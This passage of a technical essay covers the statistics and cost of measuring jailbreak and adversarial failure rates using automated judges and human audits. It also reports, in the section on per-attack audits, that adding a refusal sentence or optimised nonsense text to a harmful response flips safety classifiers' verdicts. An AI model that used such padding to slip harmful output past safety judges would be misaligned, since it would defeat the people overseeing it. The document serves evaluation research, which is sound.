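Rare failures cause the same difficulty even when the test set is small. If a model fails once in 10,000 attempts, people have to read 10,000 responses on average to find one failure, which costs about $2,700. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they have to read about 30,000, which costs $8,000. Estimating the failure rate to within about 20% requires around 100 failures, so people would have to label about a million responses.

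At such rates, an annotator with a 1% false-positive rate would report about 100 false failures for each real one, but having two other people check every report would cost less than $60. Nearly all the money goes on reading harmless responses.

Using an automated judge as a filter avoids most of that reading. A judge with a 5% false-positive rate would flag about 500 of 10,000 harmless responses, which people could check for about $130. At a 1% rate, the check would cost about $27. But people never see the harmful responses that the judge misses, so filtering is safest when the claim is only that a failure exists.

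The filter can be simple. Few stories in Redwood Research's collection involved injuries, so the team wrote rules to find texts more likely to contain one. One rule looked for the word "sliced" near a weapon such as a sword, with no mention of food such as bread. Rules like this can raise the share of useful items before anyone pays for a label, but the sample then overrepresents the kinds of injury the rules describe.

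### A contest that would check only claimed failures

Brown and colleagues proposed a contest in which attackers would search for adversarial images at their own expense and submit only those they believed had fooled a classifier.

*Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) describes a contest in which a defender's classifier would answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. It could abstain on any adversarial image, but would have to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary ones. A single confident error would break the defence. Attackers would receive the classifier's full code and could submit any picture of a bird or bicycle, such as a photograph, computer rendering or composite.

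At least three people would judge each image. All had to answer "definitely yes" for one class and "definitely no" for the other, and the form defined "definitely" as being confident that no other judge would guess the opposite. The bird or bicycle also had to fill at least half of the picture, with no part hidden or cut off, and could not be a toy or a drawing. Brown and Olsson wanted the task to be as easy as possible for defenders, so that a broken defence would be a clear failure.

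Half of the prize money would go to the first defence to survive 90 days, and the other half would fund small prizes for attackers who broke a defence. The proposal left the total amount open. Every week, the organisers would publish the submitted images and send them to the judges. Defenders could appeal to a review board if they found an image ambiguous.

This arrangement keeps labelling cheap because the cost depends on how many failures attackers claim, not how many inputs they try. An attacker could test a million images privately and submit one. The rules also limited each team to ten submissions a day. A team that submitted ten images a day for 90 days would submit 900, and labelling each three times at 27 cents per label would cost about $730.

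A successful attack would be strong evidence that a defence is flawed, since at least three people would have agreed on the correct answer without reservation. If a defence survived, that would be weaker evidence of its robustness, partly because the strict voting rule would reject some valid images. If each judge is certain about a valid image 90% of the time, independently, then all three are certain only 73% of the time. Submitting a second, similar image would raise the attacker's chance of at least one acceptance to 93%. Before awarding the main prize, the review board would also re-examine every submitted image to confirm that the rejected ones were invalid. Even then, survival would show only that nobody had found a failure for the prize money offered.

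The full contest seems never to have taken place. The organisers first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, and on Brown and colleagues' leaderboard, one of their own undefended classifiers scored as low as 1.6% on one of these. In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a classifier that scored 100% on all three. The organisers wrote in April 2020 that they were verifying this result and preparing to launch the contest, in a status note preserved by Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. A listing updated in December 2025 shows that Brown and colleagues' code was last changed in September 2020. The warm-up attacks altered images that already had labels, so the panel apparently never had to judge an image from an attacker.

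A later competition used human judges only in its final stage. *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (2021) describes three stages with 5,000 photographs each. Automated metrics scored the first two. In the third, the organisers paid people to score only the images that had fooled the target models. According to *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022), which describes the winning method, the judges gave an image zero if they thought its meaning had changed, and they also rated its quality from 1 to 5. The competition attracted 1,559 teams, so scoring 5,000 images from each would have required people to judge nearly 7.8 million images.

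Ranking teams in this way is harder than confirming that a defence has failed. The judges had to compare the quality of many images, and their scores decided the final order, so a small difference in how strict the judges were could change the winner.

### Paying people to find the failures

People can also write the adversarial examples. In *Adversarial NLI* (2019), the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and workers tried to write sentences that a language model would misjudge but another person would judge correctly. The paper acknowledges that adversarial examples probably cost more to collect than ordinary ones, because someone has to verify that each adversarial example is correct.

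*Dynabench* (2021) gives prices obtained from the researchers involved. An example in Adversarial NLI cost about $1.00 to write and check, while a checked example in MultiNLI, an ordinary collection for the same task, cost $0.64. The adversarial examples were over 50% more expensive, although wages and working methods may also have differed. *Adversarial NLI* argues that the extra cost may be worthwhile for training examples, because models learned more from them than from the same number of ordinary ones.

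Checking each example can involve several people. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) had at least three workers label each new sentence, kept the sentence if all three agreed, and removed it if more than one marked it as bad.

A dollar per example is much less than the $2,700 it would take to find a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts, but the two prices apply to very different models. The language models of 2019 made mistakes often enough for ordinary workers to find them. Suppose a worker takes a minute to write each attempt, at the same 27 cents. If the model fails on one attempt in four, each failure costs about $1.07 to find, not counting the cost of checking it. If the model fails on one in 100, each failure costs $27. Human attackers therefore become more expensive as models improve, unless they are skilled enough to find weaknesses that random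 attempts would miss.

### Specialist knowledge

Judging whether a chatbot's instructions would work can require a specialist, who costs more per hour than an ordinary labeller and may need longer. If a specialist needs ten minutes per response and charges $100 an hour, each label costs about $17, more than 60 times the 27 cents assumed above.

At that price, specialist labels for all 6,642 responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety* would cost about $111,000. Ordinary labellers could instead read all the responses first and send specialists only those in which the model complied. If the published count of 1,437 harmful responses is right, the specialist labels would then cost about $24,000.

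This division of labour fails when ordinary labellers can't recognise compliance, for example when a response hides dangerous information in technical language that looks harmless.

Before they could begin, the hired labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* had to pass a quiz of ten examples that the researchers had already labelled. Labellers can learn from a quiz where to draw the line between partial compliance and refusal, but not enough chemistry to check a synthesis.

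### Disturbing material

Labelling adversarial examples can be unpleasant. Redwood Research's contractors read stories to check whether someone gets hurt, and people who label jailbreaks read a chatbot's answers to requests for help with violence and other crimes. Even SCOOTER, which uses ordinary photographs, carried Prolific's warning about explicit or disturbing content, though its consent form stated that taking part involved no risks beyond those of normal computer use.

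Filtering does not protect labellers from the worst material, because they still read every harmful response the filter flags, with less harmless text in between.

Asking a third person to label an example only when the first two disagree reduces both cost and labellers' exposure to the material. Researchers who only need to show that a failure exists can stop once they have confirmed a few clear cases, but measuring a failure rate precisely requires people to read many more.

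Protecting labellers also costs money. A ten-minute paid break in every hour leaves 50 minutes for labelling, which raises the wage cost of each label by 20%. Labellers who can stop at any time without losing pay for completed work will leave some sets unfinished, so researchers have to recruit more people. A content warning lets people decide whether to take part, but those who accept may be less easily disturbed than those who decline. This could lower the average rating if they are rating how harmful a response is, but it matters little if they are judging whether a chatbot complied.

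## Correcting machine labels with a small human audit

People can't afford to label a million responses, but they can label a few hundred and use the results to correct the judge's count of failures. The audit sample has to include responses that the judge did not flag, since only those can show how many failures it missed.

### Sampling flagged and unflagged responses

Suppose a judge flags 1,200 of 10,000 responses. Researchers pick 300 of the flagged responses and 300 of the others at random, and shuffle them so that the labellers can't tell which are which. People confirm 210 of the flagged responses as failures and find 6 failures among the unflagged ones. In this design, called stratified sampling, each group's failure rate counts in proportion to the group's size:

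estimated rate = W₁p₁ + W₀p₀ = 0.12 × 0.70 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 10.2%.

Here W₁ and W₀ are the shares of responses that the judge flagged and did not flag, and p₁ and p₀ are the failure rates that people found in each group. With n₁ and n₀ human labels in the two groups, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(W₁²p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + W₀²p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀),

or about 1.5 percentage points. If people had labelled 600 random responses without using a judge, the margin would have been 2.4 points, and they would have needed about 1,500 labels to reach 1.5.

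The estimate assumes only that the researchers sampled randomly within each group and that the human labels are correct. The judge can be inaccurate, but the margin of error will then be wider.

An audit of flagged responses alone would put the failure rate at 0.12 × 0.70, or 8.4%, and miss about 176 of an estimated 1,016 failures. The number of missed failures is also the most uncertain part of the estimate, because people found only six in their sample of unflagged responses. The true number among all 8,800 unflagged responses could plausibly be from 65 to 380. Medical researchers have the same problem. Walter notes in *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* that doctors usually confirm a diagnosis only in people with at least one positive test.

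Human errors matter most among the unflagged responses. If labellers wrongly call 1% of harmless responses failures, about three of the six failures they found there are mistakes, and the estimate should be 9.3%. Having two more people check those six responses costs almost nothing.

### Correcting from known error rates

If researchers already know a judge's recall and false-positive rate from another audit, they can use the correction given earlier, from Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). It subtracts the false-positive rate from the reported rate and divides the result by recall minus the false-positive rate.

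In the example, the judge caught an estimated 840 of 1,016 failures, a recall of 82.7%, and wrongly flagged 360 of the other 8,984 responses, or 4.0%. The correction gives (12.0 − 4.0)/(82.7 − 4.0), which is 10.2% again.

The error rates have to come from the scaled-up totals because the audit deliberately included far more flagged responses than a random sample would. In the raw audit counts, the judge flagged 210 of 216 failures and 90 of 384 other responses. Those counts would give a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 23%, which the formula turns into an impossible failure rate of −15%.

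The correction also carries over any uncertainty in the error rates. Write r for the reported rate among N responses, θ for the corrected rate, s for recall and f for the false-positive rate. If the audit contains m₁ real failures and m₀ other responses, the variance (the square of the standard error) is approximately

[r(1 − r)/N + θ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − θ)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)².

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, gives a medical example of how large this uncertainty can be. In an East African survey, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. An earlier study had checked the test on 221 infected and 32 uninfected people. Correcting for the error rates found in that study lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About 80% of the variance comes from having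 checked only 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive. A jailbreak audit with many harmful responses but few harmless ones would have the same weakness.

Sometimes it is better to ignore the judge and use the human labels directly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* compares the two approaches, assuming a large audit and unlimited judge labels. For a judge that is right with probability q on both failures and non-failures, the correction gives the smaller variance only if the true rate lies within

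½ ± √(½ − 1/(4(2q − 1)²)).

A judge with q below about 85% never meets this condition. A judge with q of 95% meets it only when the true rate is between 6% and 94%. If that judge is used on a model that fails 2% of the time, the correction has about three times the variance of a direct human estimate with the same number of labels.

The paper placed seven language-model judges on this scale, using human preferences between chatbot answers. None did better than direct human labelling, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition. The stratified audit avoids the problem because it counts failures directly from the human labels, whereas this correction uses those labels only to measure the judge.

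### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a more general method in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. People label n responses chosen at random. The judge labels those n responses and N others. With 1 for a failure and 0 for anything else, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ judge's labels on the other responses + (1/n) Σ (human label − judge's label).

The second sum measures the judge's average error and removes it from the total. Suppose people label 600 randomly chosen responses from the example. The judge flags 72 of them, 22 wrongly, and misses 11 failures. The correction is (11 − 22)/600, or −1.8 points, which lowers the judge's 12% to 10.2%.

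With a bad judge, this correction can be noisier than the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by combining the two estimates:

λ × prediction-powered estimate + (1 − λ) × average of the human labels.

The method sets λ from the data. In the example, the best value is about 0.64. With a useless judge, λ would be near zero and the estimate would be close to the human average. The margins below treat the 10,000 responses as a sample of what the attack could produce, which adds about 0.1 points to the stratified margin given earlier.

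| How the 600 human labels are used | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Direct estimate from random responses | ±2.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from a separate random audit | ±2.4 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±2.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | ±1.7 points |
| Stratified audit, 300 flagged and 300 unflagged | ±1.6 points |
| Stratified audit, best split | ±1.5 points |

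According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), poor predictions reduce the benefit of the method but do not invalidate its results. But the judge's predictions must be independent of the data used for the estimate. If researchers edit a judge's instructions until it agrees with the audit labels, those labels will understate its errors on other responses. Researchers therefore need one set of human labels to improve the judge and another to correct for its errors.

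The audited responses must also represent the ones under test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* shows by simulation that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the audit comes from a dataset with a different true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays accurate as long as the judge's recall and false-positive rate are the same in both datasets. This helps when researchers reuse an old audit, but attacks can change those rates too.

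### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved a limit on what such corrections can save. They considered unbiased estimates from a random sample of human labels and any number of yes-or-no judge labels. Using the judge can at best be worth multiplying the number of human labels by

1/(1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the correct ones. If the judge agrees with the correct labels at least half the time but no more often than the tested model succeeds, ρ² cannot exceed one half. The factor is then at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels.

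For a safety test, the condition means that the judge mislabels at least as many responses as there are real failures. Suppose a model fails on 1% of responses, and the judge catches every failure but also flags an equal number of harmless responses. The judge is 99% accurate, yet ρ² is about 0.49, so adding its labels helps slightly less than doubling the number of human labels. Half of the flagged responses are harmless, and more labels from the judge can't show which ones.

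Dorner and colleagues found even smaller gains in most of their tests. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2-7B. The factor rose somewhat when the judge reported a probability instead of a firm answer, but it stayed below 2 when the model being judged was about as good as the judge or better.

The worked example does better. Its 600 audit labels are worth about 1,500 random ones, a factor of 2.5. One reason is that the judge is more accurate than the condition allows. It makes an estimated 536 errors (360 false alarms and 176 misses), while the model fails 1,016 times. This raises the limit for random audits to about 2.15. The rest of the gain comes from having people label a quarter of the flagged responses but only about 3% of the others, whereas the theorem assumes that every response is equally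 likely to be audited.

The bound matters more as models get safer. A judge with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate can multiply the effective number of human labels on a random sample by at most 1.33 when the true failure rate is 2%, and by at most 1.03 when it is 0.2%.

At the 2% rate, a stratified audit split evenly between flagged and unflagged responses is in theory as precise as a random audit with more than five times as many labels. But only about one unflagged response in 930 would be a failure, so an audit of 300 unflagged responses would usually find none. Even then, by the "three over n" rule, up to 1% of the unflagged responses could be failures, which would add 0.9 percentage points to a rate of 2%. The usual margin formula doesn't account for that possibility and would give a misleadingly narrow range.

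Dorner and colleagues point out that their result applies to any biased labeller, including poorly instructed crowd workers. A study could therefore have ordinary annotators label many responses and specialists audit a sample. The savings would be largest if recognising a failure is much easier than avoiding one, and would be small if the annotators make more errors than the model.

### Multiplying by precision

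*A Coin Flip for Safety* and Gao both recommend multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision. The judge's confirmed flags are also the real failures that it caught, so

reported rate × precision = true rate × recall.

The rule is therefore accurate only if the judge misses almost nothing. It works well for the HarmBench classifier on Gao's data, where recall was 97%. In the worked example, its estimate would be about 17% too low. Gao acknowledges that the rule does not fix low recall. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people labelled only flagged responses, so its corrected success rates leave out an unknown number of failures the judge missed.

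Labelling every unflagged response would be too expensive, but at the earlier estimate of 27 cents per label, a sample of 300 would cost about $80. If people found no failures in the sample, the researchers could report that fewer than about 1% of the unflagged responses were failures. In a million unflagged responses, that could still mean nearly 10,000 missed failures, so a study of rare failures would need a larger sample.

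Precision also changes with the true failure rate, so researchers can't carry it over from one model to another. Suppose a defence cuts the failure rate in the worked example from 10.2% to 2%, while the judge's recall and false-positive rate stay the same. The judge then flags 5.6% of responses, and its precision drops from 70% to 30%. Anyone who still multiplies the flagged rate by 70% will report a failure rate of 3.9%, almost twice the true rate, and the defence will appear to have removed only about half of the failures when it removed 80%.

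### From responses to prompts

Jailbreak studies usually report the share of prompts that an attack broke, with many responses to each prompt. If a prompt has k flagged responses and each flag is correct with probability π, independently of the others, then

chance of at least one real failure = 1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

If 70% of a judge's flags are correct and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one flag on a prompt is correct is 70% for one flag and 97% for three. If the judge is instead always right about some prompts and always wrong about others, the chance stays at 70% however many flags a prompt has.

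A few prompts with many flagged responses may also largely determine overall precision. Suppose an attack produces flagged responses on 100 prompts. The judge correctly flags 91 responses on each of 10 prompts and wrongly flags one response on each of the other 90. Precision is 910 out of 1,000, or 91%. Multiplying the 100 flagged prompts by that figure gives an estimate of 91 broken prompts, but the attack broke only 10. The formula with k gives about 92 because it assumes the same precision for every prompt.

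*A Coin Flip for Safety* calculated how likely a real failure was, given different numbers of flagged responses from Gemma-3-1B, a small open model. A single flag gave very little confidence that Best-of-N had succeeded on a prompt. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses per prompt instead of stopping at the first. This helps if the judge's errors vary from response to response, or if people read the flagged responses.

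A more reliable method is to sample whole prompts from those with flagged responses. People then read each prompt's flagged responses in random order until they confirm a failure or run out. The share of sampled prompts with a confirmed failure, multiplied by the share of all prompts that the judge flagged, estimates the share of all prompts on which the attack demonstrably succeeded. This is a lower limit, because the judge may have missed every failure on some prompts.

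### Dividing the budget

If every label costs the same, the best split in the worked example is about 185 flagged and 415 unflagged responses. This reduces the margin only from 1.5 points to 1.4, so an even split is a reasonable default.

Costs can change the split considerably. The number of labels in each group should be proportional to

W × √(p(1 − p)/c),

where c is the cost of one label in that group. Suppose a flagged response takes a minute to judge and an unflagged one takes 15 seconds, because most are short refusals. For the price of the original audit, people could then label 177 flagged and 792 unflagged responses, which cuts the margin to 1.2 points.

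The formula needs rough values of p before the audit begins, which researchers can estimate from a small pilot. But ten unflagged responses from the example would contain no failures 82% of the time, and with an estimate of zero, the formula would assign no further labels to that group. Researchers can avoid this by adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary non-failure before calculating, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* does when it estimates error rates from small samples. The estimated failure rate for ten responses with no failures is then 1 in 12.

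Dividing the unflagged responses further can narrow the margin of error. Suppose 7,800 of the 8,800 are stock refusals containing 6 failures, and the other 1,000, which are less obvious, contain 170. If people label 150 flagged responses, 150 of the less obvious responses and 300 refusals, the calculated margin is 1.1 points. They still need to label a fair number of refusals, because even if they found no failures in 300, the failure rate among the rest could be up to 1%.

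Researchers must also decide how many responses to send to the judge. If one human label costs C times as much as one judge label, the best number of judge labels per human label is

√(C × W₁W₀(p₁ − p₀)² / (W₁√(p₁(1 − p₁)) + W₀√(p₀(1 − p₀)))²).

The top of the fraction measures how well the judge separates failures from other responses, and the bottom measures the uncertainty left within each group. In the SCOOTER image study, a human rating cost about 35 times as much as one from GPT-4o, and at that ratio the best number for the worked example is about seven. If the judge writes out its reasoning, and a human rating therefore costs only five times as much, the best number falls to about three. The judge's cost includes the cost of generating each response.

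### A separate audit for each attack and model

The error rates in one audit may not apply to another attack or model. Edwards and colleagues similarly advise medical researchers who compare groups to correct each group with its own error rates, unless they have reason to assume that the test works equally well in both.

Gao shows how easily a judge's recall can change. He added harmless text around responses that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part unchanged. Adding a single refusal sentence at the start reversed between 39% and 88% of the verdicts from three prompted models. For Phi-3.5-mini, the least affected of the three, this would reduce recall from 65% to about 40%. Two annotators checked 80 of the reversed verdicts, covering every type of added text, and after Gao settled their five disagreements, all 80 responses still counted as harmful.

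Such responses can occur naturally when a model apologizes and then complies. A researcher who corrects that model's results using the 65% recall measured on plainer responses will underestimate its failure rate.

The refusal sentence changed only 0.4% of the HarmBench classifier's verdicts. But Gao reversed 21 of 30 verdicts by adding a string of nonsense text, which he chose using access to the classifier's internal workings. An attack optimised against an open judge could therefore make an earlier audit of that judge useless, even if researchers test the same chatbot again.

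Separate audits are still much cheaper than labelling everything. Five attacks on four models make 20 combinations, and 600 labels for each would cost about $3,200 in total at 27 cents per label. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has at least 105 human labels for every combination. With 105 labels, a precision near 50% has a margin of error of almost 10 points, so small differences between attacks are hard to establish.

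Comparing two models takes a larger audit than estimating one model's failure rate. If each model's rate has a margin of error of 1.5 points, the difference between them has a margin of about 2.1 points. Distinguishing a model with a 10% failure rate from one with a 9% rate would take far more than 600 labels for each.

### Reporting the results

Gao recommends that every study name its judge, report its precision and recall on a human-labelled sample of the same data, and show the corrected success rate beside the original. He also recommends testing whether harmless additions change the judge's verdicts, and using a dedicated classifier rather than a prompted language model. The last recommendation is less well supported than the others, because HarmBench's classifier did best in Gao's test but was only 45% accurate on some of the flagged responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

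The margin of error should include uncertainty from the human audit. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulated 1,000 judge labels and 200 human ones. Confidence intervals from the judge's labels alone almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate where the judge's errors canceled out. Intervals that included the uncertainty from both sets of labels contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

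In the same paper's test on real chatbot comparisons, the corrected intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials for each of six models. However, the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate similar models.

Publishing the audit's counts lets readers check the correction or try another. In the worked example, these counts are the 10,000 responses, the 1,200 flags, the 300 labels in each group, and the 210 and 6 failures people found. A separate table for each attack and model would also show whether the judge's errors differ between them.

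The newer corrections still need testing on attacks. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's recall and false-positive rate into the estimate and has a version for when these vary between groups of responses. Dorner and colleagues tested their limit on exam questions and chatbot answers, and the tests of corrected intervals used ordinary chatbot comparisons. The labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* come from real attacks, but they include no unflagged responses, so they can't be used to test estimates of the full failure rate. A suitable test would have people label a large random sample of responses from several attacks. Researchers would then hide most of those labels and check how closely each correction recovers the true rate from the rest.
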